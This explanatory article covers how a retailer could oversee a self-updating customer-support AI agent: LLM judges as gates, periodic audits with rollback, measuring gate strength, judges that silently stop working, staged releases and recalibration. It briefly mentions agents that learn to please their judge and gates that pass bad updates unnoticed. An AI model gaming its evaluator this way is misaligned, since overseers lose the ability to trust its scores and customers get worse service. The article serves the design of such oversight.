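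A less accurate judge saves fewer human judgments. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in 68.34% of some 55,000 comparisons. If each comparison is a two-way choice and both sides win equally often, adding verdicts from a model with that level of agreement to 200 human judgments would give only about the precision of 230 human judgments. The study therefore uses a classifier trained to predict where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, and uses the model's verdicts only on those comparisons.

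The method also works if the agent has learned to please the judge, because the marked conversations show the extra bias. But the correction has to be calculated from marked conversations with the version under test.

The employee must also choose the conversations at random. If she marked mostly complaints, the judge's average error on them wouldn't represent its average error on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, although newer versions can use earlier results to choose which items people label.

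### When the evaluation finds a problem

A gold evaluation can't protect customers if nobody acts on it. If an edit on the fifth night lowers the agent's success rate by five points, a shop with 2,000 conversations a day will have 100 more failures every day. If the gold scores stay sealed until the twentieth night, about 1,500 customers will have had worse service, although the retailer could have learned of the problem the morning after the edit.

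If the retailer does restore the old version, the labels become part of the update loop. They affect updates less often than they would in a nightly gate, but they still help determine which agent customers get. This is true even if the proposer isn't given the reason for the change, because its next proposal starts from a different version.

If an audit never triggers a rollback, the loop produces the same versions it would have produced without audits, so the run still shows what a reference-free loop can do. But the retailer kept the loop running partly because the labels showed no problem. And if researchers published only the runs that passed every audit, reference-free loops would look safer than they are.

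No procedure removes this conflict, so the retailer has to decide what it wants from the evaluation. A strict research protocol suits a trial with simulated customers, where a bad version harms nobody, but periodic audits are more suitable when the agent serves real customers.

| | Research protocol | Periodic audits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn whether the loop improves without labels | Limit harm to customers |
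| When anyone reads the results | After the loop has ended | On dates set in advance |
| Permitted response | None during the run | Rollback, under a rule written in advance |
| Test tasks | The same set for every version | A new set after each rollback |
| What the operator can claim | Labels had no influence on the run | Labels could influence the loop only through rollbacks |
| Main drawback | Bad versions stay in use | Bad versions stay in use until the next audit |

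Writing the rollback rule in advance limits the leak to one bit per audit. If the retailer audits monthly with the same 500 tasks, the error bound after a year is 11.0 points. If it replaces the tasks after every rollback, the bound for each set is at most 7.9 points. Lu's stricter conditions would require fresh tasks for every comparison.

Weekly audits would cut the longest delay from a month to a week, which in the example would reduce the extra failures during that delay from about 3,000 to 700. If the retailer used new tasks after each rollback, the bound would rise only to 8.7 points. If each conversation were run only once, 500 tasks would barely be enough to detect a five-point drop, so the retailer should run each one several times. Rollbacks would add the most work, since each would require about 25 hours of new labelling.

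## When may an update go live with neither a label nor a human decision?

Between audits, the retailer's edits still go live every night without anyone checking them. Wang and Qi, who work on a commercial platform that revises deployed agents in this way, propose a rule for which edits can skip human review. The rule depends on how well the gate distinguishes good work from bad and how easily the retailer could undo a mistake.

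### Two measurements and a rule

Verifier strength is the Matthews correlation between the gate's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same conversations. Let TP and TN be the numbers of conversations that the gate rightly passes and rightly rejects, and FP and FN the numbers it wrongly passes and wrongly rejects. Then

strength = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

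The result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose the support agent handles 90 of 100 conversations correctly. A gate that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but only because the agent is usually right. Its strength is zero, because it never rejects anything, so TN and FN are both zero and so is the top of the fraction. (The bottom is zero too, and by convention such a gate scores 0.)

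Recoverability has three parts. The most important is whether the retailer kept the old version. If it did, it can write that version back; if not, a model has to produce an undo, which must pass the same gate that the mistake passed. "Restoration fidelity" is the share of test tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change. "Blast radius" is the share whose outcome changed while the update was live. Because an agent's results vary between runs, Wang and Qi compare both figures with the variation between two runs of the unchanged agent.

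Under their rule, an update may go live unattended only if the retailer has kept the old version, measured the gate's strength and found it sufficient. Otherwise the system refuses the update and records which condition is missing, so a person can decide. The retailer needs both the old version and a strong gate. Even a strong gate makes occasional mistakes, which would be permanent without the old version. With a weak gate, the loop would keep replacing one arbitrary version with another, even if rollback were easy.

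| Update to the support agent | Old version | Strength of the gate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the prompt | Kept | Measured and sufficient | Goes live |
| Revised skill for handling returns | Kept | Measured and sufficient | Goes live |
| The same skill, after a change of judge model | Kept | No longer measured | Person decides |
| New weights, with the old ones saved | Kept | Not established | Person decides |
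| New weights, with no copy of the old ones | Lost | Any | Person decides |

Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits from start to finish, and their verdicts on the other kinds follow from the definitions.

The rule also applies regardless of what an edit is about. A line that changes the refund deadline from 30 days to 60 is as easy to restore as a new greeting, but it could cost the retailer far more in one day. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) suggests sorting updates by their possible consequences before testing them. A change of wording might then go live unattended, while even a one-line change to refunds would need a person's approval.

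### Silent gate collapse

A gate can stop working without producing an error. Before Wang and Qi's platform fine-tunes a model, a judge scores the diversity of the training set. Its prompt instructs it to reward sets that draw on many tasks and penalise those dominated by a few. Wang and Qi varied only how far one task dominated. In the deployed setup, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score after they deleted every mention of task imbalance from its prompt.

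In nine of 37 configurations, the score was the same at every level of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and the scores from both larger models did change with imbalance on the same inputs. The small judge still gave higher scores to sets drawn from more tasks, so it failed on only one of its two criteria, which is probably harder to notice than failing on both.

Wang and Qi recommend two inexpensive tests, neither of which needs gold labels.

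- **Delete the signal.** Remove the property that the gate should be judging and see whether the score changes. The retailer could cut the agent's confirmation question from some transcripts and check that the judge marks them down. The researchers' own test took 40 calls to the judge.
- **Check the guarantees.** Confirm that the technical settings the gate relies on take effect. Three of theirs did not. For example, their company's gateway dropped the required output format without reporting it.

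These tests can expose a judge that ignores evidence, but not one that misreads it. Wahi adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score shows that something is wrong.

Rewriting the judge's instruction as a numerical limit fixed the diversity gate. The new instruction was to score a set no higher than 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of its examples. The judge followed it in all 30 runs, whereas under the original wording it never scored such a set that low.

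### How strong is strong enough?

The strength of 0.70 that Wang and Qi measured on airline conversations comes from 80 runs, of which 42 had failed according to the reference. Their judge wrongly passed 4 of those and wrongly rejected 8 of the 38 successes, so

strength = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70.

The agent attempted each task four times, and the judge tended to repeat its mistakes across attempts at the same task. All four wrong passes came from one task and all eight wrong rejections came from two, which is why the interval around 0.70 is so wide.

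A second gate, which compared the agent's actions with a recorded list, had almost the same strength (0.67) but wrongly passed 21% of the failures, about twice the judge's rate. The difference may be due to chance, but gates of equal strength can still pass different shares of failures. Wang and Qi therefore suggest a separate limit on wrong passes where these are harmful.

They also tested whether weaker gates choose worse updates. They took eight candidate prompts and created gates of known strength by randomly flipping the reference's verdicts. A gate with near-zero strength chose prompts that scored 6.7 points lower on test tasks than the one a perfect gate chose. The trend was not statistically significant, and a second set of tasks, about a shop, showed no trend.

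The candidates were too similar for a clear test. The perfect gate's choice was only 6.9 points better than the average candidate, so even a random choice lost little. Wang and Qi estimate they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. A gate with no strength gives no information about quality, so gate strength must have some effect when candidates differ, but the size of that effect is unknown. The experiment may also understate the harm a real judge could do, because random errors tend to cancel out over repeated runs, while the airline judge made the same mistakes on the same tasks.

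The results don't provide a general threshold, because the strength below which losses began to rise varied between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged. The airline judge's measured strength of 0.70 is above that range, but its interval starts at 0.36, so the measurement doesn't establish that the judge is strong enough.

### What rollback restores

Keeping the old version made prompt edits reversible. After Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, 95% of tasks had the same outcome as before the edit, which is also how often two runs of the unchanged agent agreed. They then asked a model to undo an edit without seeing the old prompt. The gate refused all three of its attempts, which matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, while two runs of the original agreed on 98% of those tasks.

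Even an exact rollback can't repair what happened while the edit was live. Three accepted edits changed the outcome of 24% to 28% of tasks, compared with 8% between two runs of the unchanged agent, so about 17% of tasks changed beyond the noise. Twenty tasks went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average score stayed almost the same. At a shop with 2,000 conversations a day, a similar edit would change about 340 outcomes a day, roughly half of them for the worse.

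Other parts of the harness can be harder to restore than a prompt. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave a model 600 tasks that required it to change a harness and supply a way to undo the change. The model produced 478 changes that improved the agent, but 197 of the undo procedures failed when the researchers tried them from various starting states. None of these failures involved simple configuration settings. Changes to files, tools and the order of processing steps were harder to undo, because the undo may need details that nobody recorded beforehand.

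Saving a complete copy of the harness avoids much of this, but restoring it also removes every later change. In the file experiments in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), restoring a whole file erased legitimate work that someone had added after the agent's edit. If a manager corrects the refund deadline on Wednesday and the retailer restores Tuesday's instructions on Friday, the old deadline comes back.

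### Refunds and other irreversible actions

A fully reversible prompt edit can still cause the agent to take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the same actor must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the last condition once the customer has the money. The retailer might recover the amount later, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes that as compensation rather than restoration, a distinction it traces to database research from 1987.

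The retailer can check such actions separately from the update that led to them. *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing an agent's memory, blocks a refund until it has committed the belief that the customer is eligible. At the support desk, ordinary code could compare the purchase date with the refund policy. That code should read the deadline from a file the loop can't edit, or a bad update could change both the agent's behaviour and the check.

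Asking a person to approve every such action would bring back much of the work that automation saves. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to 1,209 harmless recorded runs and counted 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the shop would face more than 3,000 requests a day. It could require approval only for refunds above a certain amount and let code handle the rest.

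### Releasing to a few customers first

Keeping the old version helps only if there is evidence that the new one is worse. Without labels, that evidence has to come from live use, and the retailer can limit the damage by starting with a small share of customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% of traffic to a new version while monitoring satisfaction, transfers to human staff and errors. Lonkar adds that the version must not change during the trial, and that the operator should decide beforehand what will end the trial.

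Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of conversations and the retailer has a live measure that tracks success. If the new version gets 5% of traffic, detecting a five-point drop would take about three days. A version that much worse would cause about 15 extra failures in that time, compared with 300 if it had gone to everyone. At 1% of traffic, the trial would take about two weeks. A crash would show up much sooner, but a retailer that wanted to catch a five-point drop couldn't finish a trial every night.

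The trial may also come at an unrepresentative time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that a change in conditions can affect both the new version and the period used to test it. An instruction written during the Christmas rush might pass a trial in December and do badly in January.

LinkedIn runs a loop of this kind on real customers, usually once a week. The system, described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), evolves prompts without changing the model's weights, tests them for regressions and releases them in stages. It can restore the previous version if a safeguard fails. Business rules are fixed, and the system discards any prompt that breaks one. Its judges agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of 100 chats, and LinkedIn periodically recalibrates them against new human labels.

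In a two-week A/B test, the new system completed 66.6% of cancellation requests without human help, compared with 61.9% for the old hand-written agent. This measure doesn't show whether every cancellation was correct. The result is good evidence that such a system can work in production. But the test compared whole systems, which also differed in how they searched help articles, so it doesn't show how often an individual update made the agent worse.

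### How long a measurement lasts

Wang and Qi's rule still requires gold labels to measure a gate's strength, but they are needed for calibration rather than for the nightly decision. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly passes at most 5% of failures, the retailer needs to test it on about 59 separate failed tasks and have it reject them all, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the employee would have to mark about 590 conversations to find that many failures, which would take about 30 hours at three minutes each.

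Wang and Qi treat a gate's strength as unknown after any change to its model or settings, and suggest measuring it again on the same labelled set. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates this by regularly giving the judge a few items from a fixed set with human labels. The method detected a real, unannounced change of judge model in all 60 test runs. It uses a betting test like PACE's. A standard test repeated after every item raised false alarms in 75% of runs with no change.

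The fixed set needs no new labels, but it can't reveal problems with new kinds of conversation. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that scored e-commerce chats, and it changed the mix of chats partway through. After several rounds of recalibration, one judge's error was 54% lower than with its original prompt. Just after the mix changed, its error was 8% higher than with the original prompt, and by the end it was 32% lower. Recalibrating when recent errors rose did at least as well as a fixed schedule in seven of eight comparisons. But this trigger relied on an immediate human score for every chat, and a retailer with those scores wouldn't need the judge.

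An update can also change how accurately the judge scores the agent, so Lonkar recalibrates the judge for every candidate. In a simulation with a judge that strongly favoured the candidates, an uncalibrated gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the calibrated gate accepted none. The calibrated gate could still miss good updates, even with 5,000 calibration tasks per candidate for each measure. Like Schultzberg's correction, this method needs trusted scores for both versions. The retailer could use those scores to compare the versions directly, so calibrating for every candidate makes the gate depend on gold labels again.

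The retailer could spend less by rescoring the fixed set every night and labeling a new random sample of conversations every month or two and after any policy change. If a sample was overdue, the system would block new updates until someone had labeled it. The retailer would have to guess the first interval, then shorten it if a new sample showed that the judge had become less accurate.
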